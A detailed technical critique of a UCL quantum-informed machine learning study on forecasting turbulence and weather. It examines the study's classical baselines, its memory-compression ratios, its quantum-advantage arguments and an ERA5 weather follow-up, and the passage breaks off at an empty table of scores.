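Someone has to decide where the normal range ends, which Cheng and colleagues call tricky because a range that is too large lets the forecast stray far from the real behaviour. Tang, Sapsis and Azizan (2024), in *Learning Chaotic Dynamics with Embedded Dissipativity*, also object that such methods often need expert knowledge of the system. Wang and colleagues don't report the boundary they used.

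The MNO's built-in dissipation has almost no effect on a forecast of ordinary size. A forecast that fades into a smooth average flow never becomes unusually large, so the dissipation would not prevent the fading.

### The classical prior

The C-Prior comes from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a standard generative network with two halves. In UCL's version, the encoder takes a single velocity v and produces a bell curve over a hidden code z, and the decoder turns a code back into a velocity. Training maximises

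E[ln p(v|z)] − D(q(z|v)‖N(0, I)),

where q(z|v) is the encoder's bell curve, p(v|z) is the decoder's distribution of velocities, and N(0, I) is a standard bell curve. The first term is higher when the decoder recovers the original velocity. The second term keeps the codes close to the standard bell curve, so that after training the researchers can draw random codes from that curve and decode them into realistic velocities.

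With 124,418 parameters, the VAE reproduced the flow's large-scale statistics about as well as the Q-Prior, but with 300 it did not train stably and produced an overly smooth, average flow. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that quantum circuits represent such distributions much more efficiently.

The evidence supports only the conclusion that a 300-parameter quantum circuit worked better than a 300-parameter VAE. VAEs are most useful for complicated data such as images, and the target here is the distribution of a single number. A mixture of 100 bell curves can describe such a distribution in great detail with 299 free parameters (100 centres, 100 widths and 99 independent weights), and a histogram would be simpler still. Wang and colleagues report results for neither, so their comparison doesn't show that a classical prior needs 100,000 parameters.

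### How the forecasts failed

Wang and colleagues compare the models in a series of snapshots between steps 10 and 100. If the training snapshots are evenly spaced, 100 steps cover about 17 turnover times of the large eddies. Most of the classical forecasts either faded towards a smooth, time-averaged flow or developed unphysical artefacts. In the article's text, Wang and colleagues don't specify which models had which fault, but they describe the FNO and MNO forecasts as moving progressively away from the simulation.

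The C-Prior forecast lasted longer. It kept the large structures of the flow, but after step 20 (about 3.4 turnover times) it varied less and less and settled into a nearly static pattern. Its energy spectrum was slightly too low at the smallest scales. The QIML forecast in the same comparison, which used the prior from IQM's processor, continued to change.

All the percentages in the article come from comparisons with the unguided Koopman predictor on the two systems other than the channel flow. The article shows channel flow snapshots for the FNO, the MNO and the C-Prior, as well as a spectrum for the C-Prior. It reports no error figures or repeated runs for any of these three models.

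Snapshots can reveal that a forecast has stopped moving, but they are poor evidence for ranking two forecasts that both look turbulent. They are also the main support for the abstract's statement that QIML's forecasts "outperform leading PDE solvers". Here, "leading PDE solvers" can only mean neural operators, not the conventional simulation programs it would normally mean, because a conventional simulation supplied the reference data.

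It is hard to explain why the C-Prior forecast froze. During training, the forecasting network receives a prior only as a list of probabilities, so a quantum and a classical prior with the same probabilities would have the same effect. Wang and colleagues describe the differences between their two priors as small and suggest that the effects accumulate over a long forecast. But the hardware Q-Prior also led to a visibly wrong velocity distribution, yet its forecast stayed turbulent.

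The direction of the error may matter more than its size. A VAE divides the variance of the velocities into two parts:

Var(v) = Var(E[v|z]) + E[Var(v|z)].

The first part is the variation between the decoder's average outputs for different codes, and the second is the random spread around each average. Researchers who generate samples from a VAE often use only the averages, which loses the second part. If that part were 5% of the total, the C-Prior would steer the forecast towards velocities with 5% too little variance. This bias would be harmful because the model already tends to freeze. Noise in a quantum processor usually has the opposite effect and broadens the distribution.

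Different penalty weights or random starting values could also explain the result. Wang and colleagues publish the VAE's training curve and the spectrum of the resulting forecast, but not the C-Prior's velocity distribution. Plotting that distribution beside the Q-Prior's would show whether the C-Prior was too narrow.

### Fairness

Wang and colleagues argue that their comparisons isolate the effect of the Q-Prior, because all the models used the same data and one-step rollout. This is a good argument when comparing the two Koopman predictors, which differ only in the statistical penalties. The neural operators also differ from QIML in design and size, so their failure can't show how much the prior contributed.

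The researchers could separate the effects of the prior and the Koopman design by adding the KL and MMD penalties to the FNO's loss, since these penalties require only a predicted frame and a target distribution. If the FNO's predictions then stayed turbulent, the prior would be useful beyond UCL's network. Otherwise, the Koopman design probably contributed more to the UCL model's success.

The neural operators' large size may have hurt their performance, because the training set contains only about 1.95 million velocities. The FNO has 18 parameters per velocity and the MNO has 23, which makes overfitting a real danger. Wang and colleagues find the operators' failure "particularly striking" given their size. They report no smaller version, although an FNO with 32 channels and 16 frequencies in each direction would need only about 0.6 million wave weights.

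Wang and colleagues also leave out details that would help a reader judge how well they trained the neural operators. They give 500 epochs for the Koopman predictors but no figure for the FNO or MNO, and they don't name the loss. Cheng and colleagues describe FNOs as minimising Sobolev losses, which can penalise errors in a field's slopes as well as its values. If both are weighted equally, an error in a wave of wavenumber 10 counts about 50 times as much as the same error at wavenumber 1, so training puts more emphasis on getting fine detail right. The README for Wang and colleagues' code lists a script for the classical baseline but none for either neural operator.

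Another objection concerns the one-step rollout. Wang and colleagues themselves call the weakness of neural operators in this setting "well documented", citing a 2023 paper by McCabe and colleagues on the stability of such models. A common remedy is to train the network on short rollouts so that it learns to handle its own errors. Neither the classical models nor QIML were trained this way, but QIML had the statistical penalties to compensate.

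Training on rollouts might not have prevented the smoothing, however. In the simplified model of the freezing forecast, a network multiplies each fluctuation by a at every step, and the true fluctuations have a correlation of r = 0.95 from one frame to the next. If the correlation after j frames is r^j, the expected squared error j steps ahead is

1 − 2(ar)^j + a^(2j).

The best choice is a = r for every j, so the forecast fades however long the training rollouts are. Longer rollouts even favour fading more strongly, because keeping the fluctuations at full strength raises the error by 2.6% at one step but by 25% at ten. One-step training therefore explains artefacts better than it explains smoothing, and a fair test of the smoothing problem needs classical methods that also constrain the statistics.

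Wang and colleagues attribute the neural operators' trouble to the lack of a closed-form equation governing the channel slice. This explanation is less convincing, because none of these networks uses an equation. They all learn from snapshots and lack the same information about the fluid arriving from upstream.

The most important gap is that the comparison includes no other methods designed for long forecasts. The preprint reports no runs with DySLIM on any of the three systems, and none with a forecaster based on diffusion models, which generate detail by repeatedly removing noise. Wang and colleagues cite PDE-Refiner, a 2023 method that uses a similar process to keep long rollouts accurate, but they don't test it.

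### Classical methods in 2025 and 2026

PFNN is a natural rival to QIML because it aims for the same long-run statistics without receiving any statistical target. Cheng and colleagues compared it with an ordinary Koopman network, an FNO and an MNO, training all of them on single steps. Lower values are better throughout:

| Test | Koopman | FNO | MNO | PFNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, error over 10 steps | 1.71 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
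| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, KL divergence of long-run distribution | 52.5 | 142.7 | 24.5 | 9.4 |
| Kolmogorov flow, error over 10 steps | 10.06 | 4.22 | 3.81 | 3.42 |
| Kolmogorov flow, error in turbulent kinetic energy | 1.81 | 2.10 | 1.58 | 1.36 |

The FNO was much more accurate than the ordinary Koopman network over ten steps, but its long-run statistics were worse. PFNN did best on all four measures, although its lead in the third row is uncertain. The errors in that row varied by about 4 between starting states, so each model's average over 50 starting states is uncertain by roughly 0.6.

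On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the FNO's typical short-range error was less than a third of the ordinary Koopman network's. A 9% improvement like QIML's would still leave that network much less accurate than the FNO. UCL's baseline has the unitarity constraint and is probably better than the ordinary network, but without FNO results on UCL's data, nobody can tell whether QIML was the most accurate model available for either of the first two systems.

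A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) instead sought a guarantee that forecasts would stay within bounds. On 20 November 2026, Chandler announced in *New approach enables physically consistent AI models of chaotic systems* that the group's method had been published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. "Chaos does not mean anything can happen," said Navid Azizan, one of its developers. In a 2024 preprint, the same three researchers tested the approach on Lorenz 96, a small model of the atmosphere, and on a simplified Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation.

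Tang, Goertzen and Azizan (2025), in *ECO*, extended the idea to neural operators. Their model learns an energy-like function V, which measures how far a state w is from a learned centre w_c:

V(w) = (w − w_c)ᵀ Q (w − w_c).

Here Q is a learned matrix that gives some parts of the field more weight than others. The model then requires each new state to satisfy

V(next) ≤ 0.99 × max(V(now), c),

where c marks the edge of the normal range. If the network's prediction breaks this rule, a final layer moves it back to the permitted boundary. In the simplest case, where V is the squared distance from the centre, a prediction with an energy of 400 and a limit of 100 would end up at half its original distance. The MNO has a similar purpose, but this model learns the shape and centre of the permitted region from the data and comes with a proof that its forecasts can't grow without limit.

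The constraint had a large effect on ordinary neural operators, even with one-step training. At a Reynolds number of 500, an unconstrained FNO blew up on Kolmogorov flow, while the constrained version ran for 8,000 steps with realistic statistics. The KL divergence from the simulated distribution fell from 1.53 to 0.0035, and on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation it fell from 5.2 to 0.09. The constraint isn't always necessary, though. At a Reynolds number of 40, on the grid used for training, the FNO scored 0.042 without it and 0.044 with it.

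By the time the UCL article appeared, classical methods could already produce long, stable forecasts of two of its three types of system, the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation and Kolmogorov flow. Stability on these two systems therefore does not require a quantum-trained prior. Some of the classical forecasts ran for many more steps than UCL's 500 and 1,000, although the steps may not represent the same amount of time. Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2026) report in *Panda* that a classical model trained only on small chaotic systems could forecast partial differential equations without retraining.

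It is harder to tell whether either method would work on the channel flow. Tang and colleagues set an upper limit on energy but no lower one, so a forecast stuck at the average flow could satisfy their rule forever. Their method would stop a channel forecast from blowing up, but there is no reason to expect it to prevent freezing. PFNN is more promising because its nearly unitary matrix doesn't shrink the encoded state. But UCL's unguided predictor has a similar constraint and froze anyway, possibly because it decodes and re-encodes the flow at every step. PFNN's published algorithm appears to advance the encoded state without decoding it between steps, so running it on the channel data would be a useful test.

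PFNN and the MIT methods have no published results for channel flow, and *ECO* tests Kolmogorov flow only up to half of UCL's Reynolds number. The only documented overlap in data is DySLIM's use of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky set. Other groups could run all these methods on UCL's public datasets.

A search in early December 2026 found no such head-to-head test, independent replication or detailed critique of the UCL article. The closest quantum work it found was Salatino, Mariani and colleagues' (2026) *Forecasting low-dimensional turbulence via multi-dimensional hybrid quantum reservoir computing*. That paper uses a different method and forecasts two much smaller chaotic systems with a five-qubit model, so its results neither confirm nor contradict UCL's.

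## The memory claim: what was compressed, and whether it needed a quantum computer

The announcement's claim of "hundreds of times less memory" is based on comparing the size of the simulation data files with that of the trained circuit files. Wang and colleagues work through the calculation in their supplement, and for two of the three systems they get a much smaller ratio than the article's table gives.

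| System | Raw data | Q-Priors | Ratio in the article | Ratio from the supplement's sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 300 MB | 0.25 MB | 1,200:1 | 250:1 |
| Kolmogorov flow | 400 MB | 0.40 MB | 1,000:1 | 360:1 |
| Channel flow | 500 MB | 2.3 MB | 200:1 | 200:1 |

The preprint reports a compression ratio of 220:1 for the channel flow, which is about 500 MB divided by 2.3 MB. The published paper's ratio of 200:1 is consistent with the 2.5 MB that the supplement lists for the same circuits.

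### Redoing the sums

For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the researchers reduce each of the 1,200 trajectories to 256 frames of 128 points. At eight bytes per value, one trajectory takes up

256 × 128 × 8 = 262,144 bytes,

or about 0.25 MB, so the whole set takes up about 300 MB. Each trajectory has its own circuit with 120 angles, which need 960 bytes, or about 1 kB with labels. The 1,200 circuits therefore take up 1.2 MB, and the ratio is 250:1.

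The article's table lists 0.25 MB where this 1.2 MB should be. Since 0.25 MB is the size of one reduced trajectory, someone probably copied it into the wrong column. The main text gives 1.4 MB, which would make the ratio about 210:1.

For Kolmogorov flow, the table seems to compare the data from 40 trajectories with the circuits from one. Its 400 MB matches all 40 trajectories on the 64-by-64 grid, while its 0.40 MB is close to the size of the circuits for one trajectory. The supplement counts a single trajectory for both. Its 320 snapshots on the larger 256-by-256 grid take up 160 MB, and 320 circuits of 1.4 kB each take up 0.44 MB.

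The channel-flow arithmetic is consistent, but it includes data that neither the circuits nor the network use. One velocity component takes about 170 MB over the 595 snapshots, and Wang and colleagues reach 500 MB by counting all three. With one component, the ratio falls to about 68:1. On the 64-by-64 grid the network uses, the same snapshots take 19.5 MB, and the ratio is about 8:1.

The grid also affects the ratio for the other systems. A Kolmogorov snapshot on the network's grid is 23 times the size of its circuit, rather than 360 times. For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, counting the full dataset would raise the ratio to about 8,000:1. The supplement gives that dataset's size as 12.3 GB, but 1.2 billion values at eight bytes each make 9.8 GB. The ratio for these experiments can range from 8:1 to 8,000:1, depending on which version of the data one counts.

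### A summary compared with a dataset

A compression ratio normally compares two forms of the same information. A zip file restores the original exactly, and a JPEG restores a photograph approximately. Nobody can restore a flow field from a Q-Prior, which most probably holds a histogram of velocities. The average velocity also summarizes the channel data, and it takes eight bytes to store, a ratio of about 60 million to one. Such ratios mean little until someone specifies what the smaller file must reproduce and how accurately.

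Wang and colleagues suggest that computing centres could one day exchange Q-Priors instead of datasets of hundreds of gigabytes. That would help a centre that wanted only the statistics, but one that wanted to train its own QIML network would still need the flow fields. A centre that wanted only forecasts would need the finished network, which takes up about 18 MB with or without a prior, seven times the size of all the channel-flow circuits together.

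### The same statistics in an ordinary file

A fairer comparison would be with an ordinary histogram, which holds the same kind of information as the Q-Prior. Wang and colleagues don't publish one, but the sizes follow from simple multiplication. For 595 channel-flow snapshots with one histogram each, the totals are:

| Bins per histogram | Stored as eight-byte probabilities | Stored as two-byte counts |
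|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.2 MB | 0.3 MB |
| 1,024 | 4.9 MB | 1.2 MB |
| 32,768 | 156 MB | 39 MB |

The supplement lists 2.0 MB for the ten-qubit hardware circuits and 2.3 to 2.5 MB for the fifteen-qubit emulated ones. The 2.0 MB may be a projection, since the reported running time was probably too short to train 595 circuits on the processor. At 1,024 bins, double-precision histograms take up about twice as much space as the circuits, and at 256 bins, the resolution of the hardware run, about half as much.

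A histogram doesn't need double precision. A snapshot on the network's grid has 4,096 velocities, so no bin can hold a count above 4,096, and two bytes store any such count exactly. The circuit files could also be smaller. Each is 4.3 kB, but its 240 angles need only 1.9 kB in double precision.

For the simpler systems, the circuits are smaller than the tables. The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky circuit describes 1,024 bins with 960 bytes of angles, while a table of two-byte counts needs 2,048 bytes. But the circuit only approximates the histogram that the table stores exactly, so even this twofold saving loses some accuracy.

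All these totals assume a separate prior for each snapshot or trajectory. If the network trains against one pooled distribution, as the published code suggests, it needs only one prior. That prior would take up 8 kB as a 1,024-bin histogram in double precision and 1 to 4 kB as a circuit, so the saving would have no practical value.

### Where a circuit could be more economical

The circuit's advantage grows with the number of bins. Each extra qubit doubles the number of possible outcomes but adds only three angles per layer. At fifteen qubits, a full table has 32,768 entries, while the circuit has 240 parameters, according to the article. In double precision, the 595 tables would take up about 60 times as much space as the circuits.

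However, the channel data contain too few velocities to fill tables of that size. All 595 snapshots together have 2.4 million velocities on the network's grid, or about 74 per bin. The random variation in a typical bin is about 12%, so much of the fine detail in the table is sampling noise. The individual snapshots can also be stored in less space by listing the bin number of each velocity. At two bytes per number, the whole set takes 4.9 MB, only about twice the size of the circuits.

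Wang and colleagues estimate that a fully connected neural network would need about 250,000 weights to approximate an arbitrary distribution over 1,024 points, roughly 800 times their circuit's limit of 300. They don't compare the circuit with a table, which needs only 1,023 numbers to represent any such distribution exactly, since the last probability follows from the others.

The circuit can also represent only a small family of distributions, because its 120 angles can't control 1,023 probabilities independently. It saves space when the target is close to one of those distributions. Classical formulas save space in the same way. A bell curve, for example, describes any number of bins with two parameters if the data are roughly bell-shaped.

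### Several locations at once

A better case for the circuit involves the joint distribution of velocities at several places, which the June follow-up introduced. Suppose that there are k locations, each with B velocity ranges. A full table of the joint distribution needs Bᵏ − 1 numbers. If the locations are statistically independent, k(B − 1) numbers are enough. With 32 ranges per location, the counts are:

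| Locations | Full table | Independent locations | Qubits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 31 | 5 |
| 2 | 1,023 | 62 | 10 |
| 3 | 32,767 | 93 | 15 |
| 8 | 1.1 trillion | 248 | 40 |

Wang and colleagues show that a circuit can store such a distribution with a number of parameters that grows only as a power of the number of qubits. For eight locations, that would be far fewer parameters than the full table has entries. The result applies only if a reasonably small circuit can produce the distribution, and they don't prove that this is true for turbulence.

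The result doesn't help the April article's single-site prior, for which the full table and the independent model are the same size.

In the revised version of the follow-up, from October 2026, Wang and colleagues compare a two-location circuit with classical models of similar size. The circuit had 170 parameters, against 1,023 entries in the full table. They measured how well each model reproduced the covariance, the average product of the two locations' departures from their own averages:

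Cov(a, b) = ⟨(a − ⟨a⟩)(b − ⟨b⟩)⟩.

The correlation between two locations is positive when high values at one tend to accompany high values at the other. The circuit's relative error was 2.31 × 10⁻⁴, while the best compact classical model's was 3.74 × 10⁻³, about 16 times as large. On other measures, the classical models were competitive.

This is the most direct evidence so far that a small circuit can describe such statistics compactly. Its practical importance is less clear, because the covariance of two locations is a single number that an ordinary computer can calculate from the data and store in eight bytes. If a full distribution is needed, a two-variable bell curve with five parameters can match almost any covariance. Even the classical model's error was only 0.37%, whereas noise on IQM's processor removed nearly a third of the correlation in the hardware test.

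An accurate covariance can also hide an inaccurate distribution. In the June version, Wang and colleagues report that the circuit for their hardware runs matched the covariance of the weather data to within 0.4% or better. Yet the correlation between the two locations was 0.71 in the circuit's distribution and 0.91 in the data. Correlation is covariance divided by the spread at each location:

r = Cov(a, b) / (σₐσᵦ).

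If the covariance is right but r is too low, the product of the two spreads must be too large, here by a factor of 0.91/0.71, or about 1.28. The circuit apparently produced the right covariance by making the values at each location vary too much.

### Tensor networks, a classical alternative

A full table and a model of independent locations are two extremes, and classical methods can also work between them. One such method writes the joint distribution of two locations as a sum of χ products:

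p(a, b) = f₁(a)g₁(b) + f₂(a)g₂(b) + … + f_χ(a)g_χ(b).

With χ = 1, the locations are independent. With χ = 2 and 32 velocity ranges, the sum can represent some correlation using 128 numbers, fewer than the circuit's 170 parameters. With χ = 32, it can reproduce any table exactly.

A tensor network extends this idea to a chain of locations. Each velocity range at each location has its own small matrix, and multiplying the matrices for a combination of velocities gives its probability. For eight locations and matrices of size 10 by 10, the network needs about 20,000 numbers instead of 1.1 trillion. The method works badly when distant parts of the chain are strongly correlated, because the matrices then have to be larger.

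In 2025, the University of Oxford announced that Nikita Gourianov and colleagues had applied tensor networks to the statistics of turbulence. They treated the turbulent fluctuations as random variables and calculated their probability distribution without simulating each swirl. To do this, they solved a Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a probability distribution shifts and spreads over time. Ordinary methods can't solve it for turbulence because the distribution depends on too many variables, but the tensor network compressed the distribution enough to make the calculation possible. The program took a few hours on a single processor core, while an equivalent conventional algorithm would take several days on an entire supercomputer.

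The Oxford result concerns computing time, and the announcement gives no storage ratio to compare with UCL's. Oxford's method also calculates the distribution from equations, whereas a Q-Prior learns it from data. Still, Oxford's work is evidence that a classical format can compress turbulence statistics that involve many variables at once. Wang and colleagues argue in general terms that classical generative models struggle with such distributions, but they report no comparison with tensor networks in the April article.

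In their introduction, Wang and colleagues set aside "quantum-inspired" algorithms because classical simulations can't make native use of entanglement. Classical hardware can't, but tensor networks can represent the correlations that entanglement produces, and physicists developed them largely for that purpose. The computing resources they need depend on the amount of entanglement, which is small in a shallow circuit. A layer that links only neighbouring qubits in a line can at most double the necessary bond dimension, χ. The four-layer Kuramoto–Sivashinsky circuit therefore needs a χ of no more than 16.

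### The argument for a practical quantum advantage

Wang and colleagues base their broader claim on the fact that an n-qubit state has 2ⁿ amplitudes, so a few qubits can, in a sense, hold an enormous list of numbers. Holevo's bound seems to make this useless, because recovering the whole list would take an exponential number of measurements.

They argue that QIML doesn't need the whole list of probabilities. A chaotic system's attractor occupies only a small part of its state space, so describing its invariant measure should take much less information than listing 2ⁿ unrelated probabilities. According to the supplement, the number of measurements needed for training should grow only as a power of the number of angles and of the desired precision. A quantum computer could then learn the distribution and supply the useful statistics with manageable resources.

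The argument explains why Holevo's bound doesn't prevent QIML from working, but not why the method would need a quantum computer. If the flow's statistics are compressible, a classical model can compress them too, and classical models can also learn from a limited number of samples. To demonstrate a quantum advantage, researchers would have to show that circuits compress these particular statistics much better than any classical model can. Wang and colleagues suggest that classical models based on local interactions would need a number of parameters that grows faster than any power of the system's size, but acknowledge that a rigorous lower bound is still an open problem.

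The figures in the storage table don't depend on quantum memory. The files contain rotation angles, which are ordinary numbers stored on disk, and the quantum state exists only while the circuit is running. The circuit is in effect a formula that turns 240 stored numbers into 32,768 probabilities, so the storage saving is the same whether a quantum processor or a laptop evaluates it.

The supplement also argues that quantum circuits have an advantage in sampling, because each run produces an independent sample. Classical programs often sample a complicated distribution by taking a random walk through the possible states, and the walk can get stuck in one region for a long time. Avoiding this could be a benefit for a distribution over entire flow fields, but a classical program can sample a histogram without a random walk. It picks a random number between 0 and 1 and looks up the matching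 bin in a running total of the bins' probabilities, which takes about 15 comparisons for 32,768 bins.

### Emulating the circuits

An emulator stores each amplitude as two real numbers, which take up 16 bytes in double precision. The memory for a complete quantum state is therefore 16 × 2ⁿ bytes:

| Qubits | Amplitudes | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 16 kB |
| 15 | 32,768 | 0.5 MB |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 17 MB |
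| 30 | 1.07 billion | 17 GB |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 18 million GB |

The largest circuit in the article is small enough to emulate on a phone. It has fifteen qubits, six layers and about 350 gates, each of which updates at most 32,768 amplitudes. A laptop can complete all of these simple updates, fewer than 12 million in total, in a fraction of a second. The emulator also gives exact probabilities, without sampling noise. Emulated priors produced both headline accuracy figures and kept the channel-flow forecast turbulent.

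Wang and colleagues present the method's modest hardware requirements as a strength, listing it beside quantum algorithms that need far more qubits or much deeper circuits. Small circuits make the method practical on today's noisy processors, but their size also lets ordinary computers emulate them. The list includes random circuit sampling, a benchmark designed to be hard for classical computers, which used 53 qubits.

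The article's near-term target is about 50 qubits with fewer than 20 layers. Storing the full state of 50 qubits would take 18 million gigabytes. Tensor networks could handle the shallower circuits. With five layers linking neighbours in a line, the bond dimension χ is at most 32, and the whole state takes up less than 2 MB. With nearly 20 layers, χ could reach hundreds of thousands, and emulation might become impractical. A quantum processor could become necessary at that size if the flow's statistics require a circuit that deep.

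The training method would also have to change, because the KL term needs a complete list of probabilities. A 50-qubit circuit has about 10¹⁵ bins, too many to list, and even a billion measurements would leave almost all of them empty. The network would have to learn from samples or a few selected averages instead. A quantum advantage would then depend on whether those averages are hard to obtain classically.

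### What the two-copy theorem proves

In the June follow-up, Wang and colleagues prove an advantage for a specific measurement task involving Pauli observables, the standard quantities one can measure on a set of qubits. Each Pauli observable assigns X, Y or Z to each qubit, or leaves the qubit out. Each of the chosen measurements gives +1 or −1, and the observable is the average of their product over many runs. Observables that use only Z, called diagonal observables, depend on the ordinary outcome probabilities. Those with X or Y also depend on the phases of the amplitudes, which a histogram doesn't show.

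The learner receives identical copies of an unknown quantum state and has to finish measuring them before being told the observable. The learner must then estimate the size of the observable's average to within an error η. A learner who measures one copy at a time has to choose between X, Y and Z without knowing which will matter, and most of those choices are useless.

With two copies, the learner can pair each qubit with its twin and measure each pair in the Bell basis, a set of four entangled states. Every outcome determines the products XX, YY and ZZ at once. For the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, for example, they are +1, −1 and +1. Once someone names an observable, the learner multiplies the relevant values for all the pairs and averages over the runs. The result is the square of the desired average, so the learner can use the same records for any observable of this type.

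The number of copy pairs needed is proportional to

ln(1/δ)/η⁴,

where δ is the permitted chance of failure. It doesn't depend on the number of qubits. Any method that measures one copy at a time needs a number of copies that grows at least in proportion to 2ⁿ.

With η = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, Wang and colleagues needed a median of 500 to 800 pairs of copies in simulation. For 16 qubits, a well-known single-copy method would need 3¹⁶/0.2², or about 1.1 billion copies, so they report a ratio of 1.3 million to one. But the proven minimum for single-copy methods grows only as 2ⁿ for n qubits, which is 65,536 at 16 qubits, and the best such method may scale anywhere between 2ⁿ and 3ⁿ. The team also ran the two-copy measurement on IQM's processors with up to 32 qubits, 16 for each copy.

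However, with an error of 0.2, the learner can't distinguish an average of 0.1 from zero. Because of the fourth power in the formula, reducing the error to 0.02 would take 10,000 times as many pairs. Squaring also removes the sign, so the method can't show whether two quantities rise together or move in opposite directions.

The theorem assumes that the learner doesn't know the circuit's angles. Wang and colleagues state that anyone who knows them can calculate the answer by simulation, in a time that grows as 2ⁿ, and that they don't claim their 16-qubit test is classically intractable. The state in that test takes up about 1 MB. In QIML, the people who want the statistics have trained the circuit themselves, so they always know the angles.

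The theorem's advantage also depends on the learner not knowing in advance which observable to estimate. If researchers know which one they want, they can measure it directly, and about 150 single copies are enough for any number of qubits, with the same error and chance of failure. The covariance that guides the main weather forecasts is a known, diagonal quantity, so ordinary measurements can supply it and the theorem gives no advantage.

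Wang and colleagues define a practical quantum advantage as requiring both a proven separation between quantum and classical methods in a relevant resource and a working example in a problem of scientific value. They meet these conditions with different tasks. The proof concerns arbitrary Pauli observables on an unknown state, while the improved forecasts come from simple statistics of simulated circuits.

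Their closest attempt to connect the two uses the direction of the flow. They encode the direction θ at each location as the phase of a qubit, which makes the agreement between the directions at locations A and B a non-diagonal observable. On hardware, the median difference from the exact value was 0.032. But the researchers chose this single quantity beforehand, and an ordinary computer can calculate it by averaging exp[i(θ_A − θ_B)] over the flow data. In the June version, they suggest that more complicated phase statistics could lead to an observable that has a physical meaning and falls within the scope of the proof.

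### How the claim compares with other work

Measuring entangled copies is better justified when the system being studied is itself quantum. Caltech's *Quantum learning advantage on a scalable photonic platform* (2025) describes how an international team used entanglement to measure a quantum system's properties in less than 15 minutes. The researchers estimated that the same task would have taken 20 million years without entanglement. QIML's data, however, come from a classical simulation, so researchers can calculate the flow's statistics without preparing a quantum state.

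Classical data can also remove an apparent quantum advantage. *Power of data in quantum machine learning* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2021) showed that some quantities that are hard to compute from scratch become easy to predict once a classical model has examples to learn from. Classical models could compete with quantum ones even on problems tailored to quantum computers. QIML always starts with examples, so the difficulty of computing those examples wouldn't by itself establish a quantum advantage.

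More recent theory allows for a quantum advantage under some conditions. Lewis, Gilboa and McClean (2025), in *Quantum advantage for learning shallow neural networks with natural data distributions*, studied a model in which the learner obtains averages from quantum states that encode the data. Earlier work in this model had found exponential advantages for uniformly distributed inputs and none for arbitrary ones. Lewis and colleagues found an efficient quantum algorithm for learning periodic functions of a weighted sum of the inputs under several non-uniform distributions. This makes an advantage on realistic data more plausible, but the result doesn't apply to QIML, which trains on ordinary samples rather than data encoded in quantum states.

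Wang and colleagues cite a warning in *The vast world of quantum advantage*, a 2025 analysis by Hsin-Yuan Huang, Soonwon Choi, Jarrod McClean and John Preskill, that better classical algorithms have overtaken many earlier claims of quantum advantage. Wang's team also accepts that large classical generative models might match QIML's forecasts, but argues that such models are unlikely to reproduce the underlying compression, in which the number of qubits grows only as the logarithm of the number of outcomes. Ordinary binary labels scale the same way, since 15 bits can number 32,768 bins, but describing the probabilities of those bins compactly is harder.

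## The June 2026 test on real weather data

The three flows in the April article were simulated. For their June follow-up, Wang, Xue and Coveney, joined by Minh Chung of the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre, trained a QIML model on a record of the real atmosphere.

The record is ERA5, a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A reanalysis combines past observations with a physical weather model to produce global maps that include places where nobody took a measurement. The researchers used one quantity from ERA5, the height at which the air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. This height averages roughly 5.5 kilometres and is lower in cold air and higher in warm air. Large-scale winds roughly follow its contours, so one map of it gives a good picture of the weather pattern.

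The grid had points every 1.5 degrees, so each map contained 121 × 240 = 29,040 heights. The researchers trained the network on data from 1979 to 2015 and tested it on data from 2016 and 2017. The network received one day's map and predicted the next day's, and ten such steps made a 240-hour forecast. Its input included no winds, temperatures or humidity, so it lacked much of the information that determines the next day's weather. The input had been similarly incomplete for the channel slice.

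### Anomaly correlation

Even a poor forecast correctly has lower heights near the poles than in the tropics. To avoid giving credit for this, forecasters subtract the long-term average c at each place and compare what is left, the anomalies. If f is the forecast and a is the actual height, the anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC) is

ACC = Σ w(f − c)(a − c) / √[Σ w(f − c)² × Σ w(a − c)²],

where the sums run over the grid and w is the cosine of the latitude, which corrects for the crowding of grid points near the poles. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one with no relation to the weather scores about 0.

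Suppose three places of equal weight have anomalies of +100, −50 and 0 metres, and the forecast gives +60, −60 and +20. The ACC is 9,000/(87.2 × 111.8), or 0.92. Halving all three forecast anomalies would not change the ACC, so it measures whether the highs and lows are in the right places but not whether they are strong enough.

ECMWF considers the predicted positions of weather systems to have no forecasting value when the anomaly correlation is below 0.6. The US weather service also uses this level. NOAA's *GEFS Anomaly Correlation Coefficient (2017–2024)* plots how many days ahead its ensemble forecasts reach scores of 0.8 and 0.6.

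### The covariance penalty

In the April article, Wang and colleagues used the KL and MMD terms to compare the distribution in a predicted frame with the Q-Prior. For the weather model they replaced both with a penalty on covariance:

L = L_rec + λ‖Σ̂ − Σ_Q‖²_F.

L_rec is the usual squared error of the next map. Σ̂ is the covariance of the model's forecasts over a 48-hour window, Σ_Q is the covariance calculated from the Q-Prior, and ‖·‖²_F is the sum of the squared entries. The loss has no unitarity term because the researchers built the Koopman matrix with the Cayley map, a formula that produces only unitary matrices.

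For two locations, the target might have variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.9. If the forecast's fluctuations lose half their variance, its variances are 0.5 and its covariance is 0.45, and the penalty before weighting is 2(0.5²) + 2(0.45²) = 0.905. If Σ̂ measures departures from the average over the window, a forecast that has stopped changing has zero variance and covariance, which raises the penalty to 3.62, so the penalty acts directly against freezing.

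The formula does not fully specify what Σ_Q contains. A full covariance matrix for 29,040 places would have 843 million entries, and a 48-hour window holds only two or three daily maps, far too few to estimate it. The circuit has ten qubits, five for each of two locations, and Wang and colleagues elsewhere call its covariance target a scalar. The penalty therefore probably compares one covariance, or a few, averaged over many pairs of places.

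### The scores

The comparison included the Koopman predictor without the penalty, an FNO and an adaptive version of it (AFNO).

| Hours ahead | ACC, QIML | ACC, Koopman | ACC, FNO | ACC, AFNO | RMSE, QIML | RMSE, Koopman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
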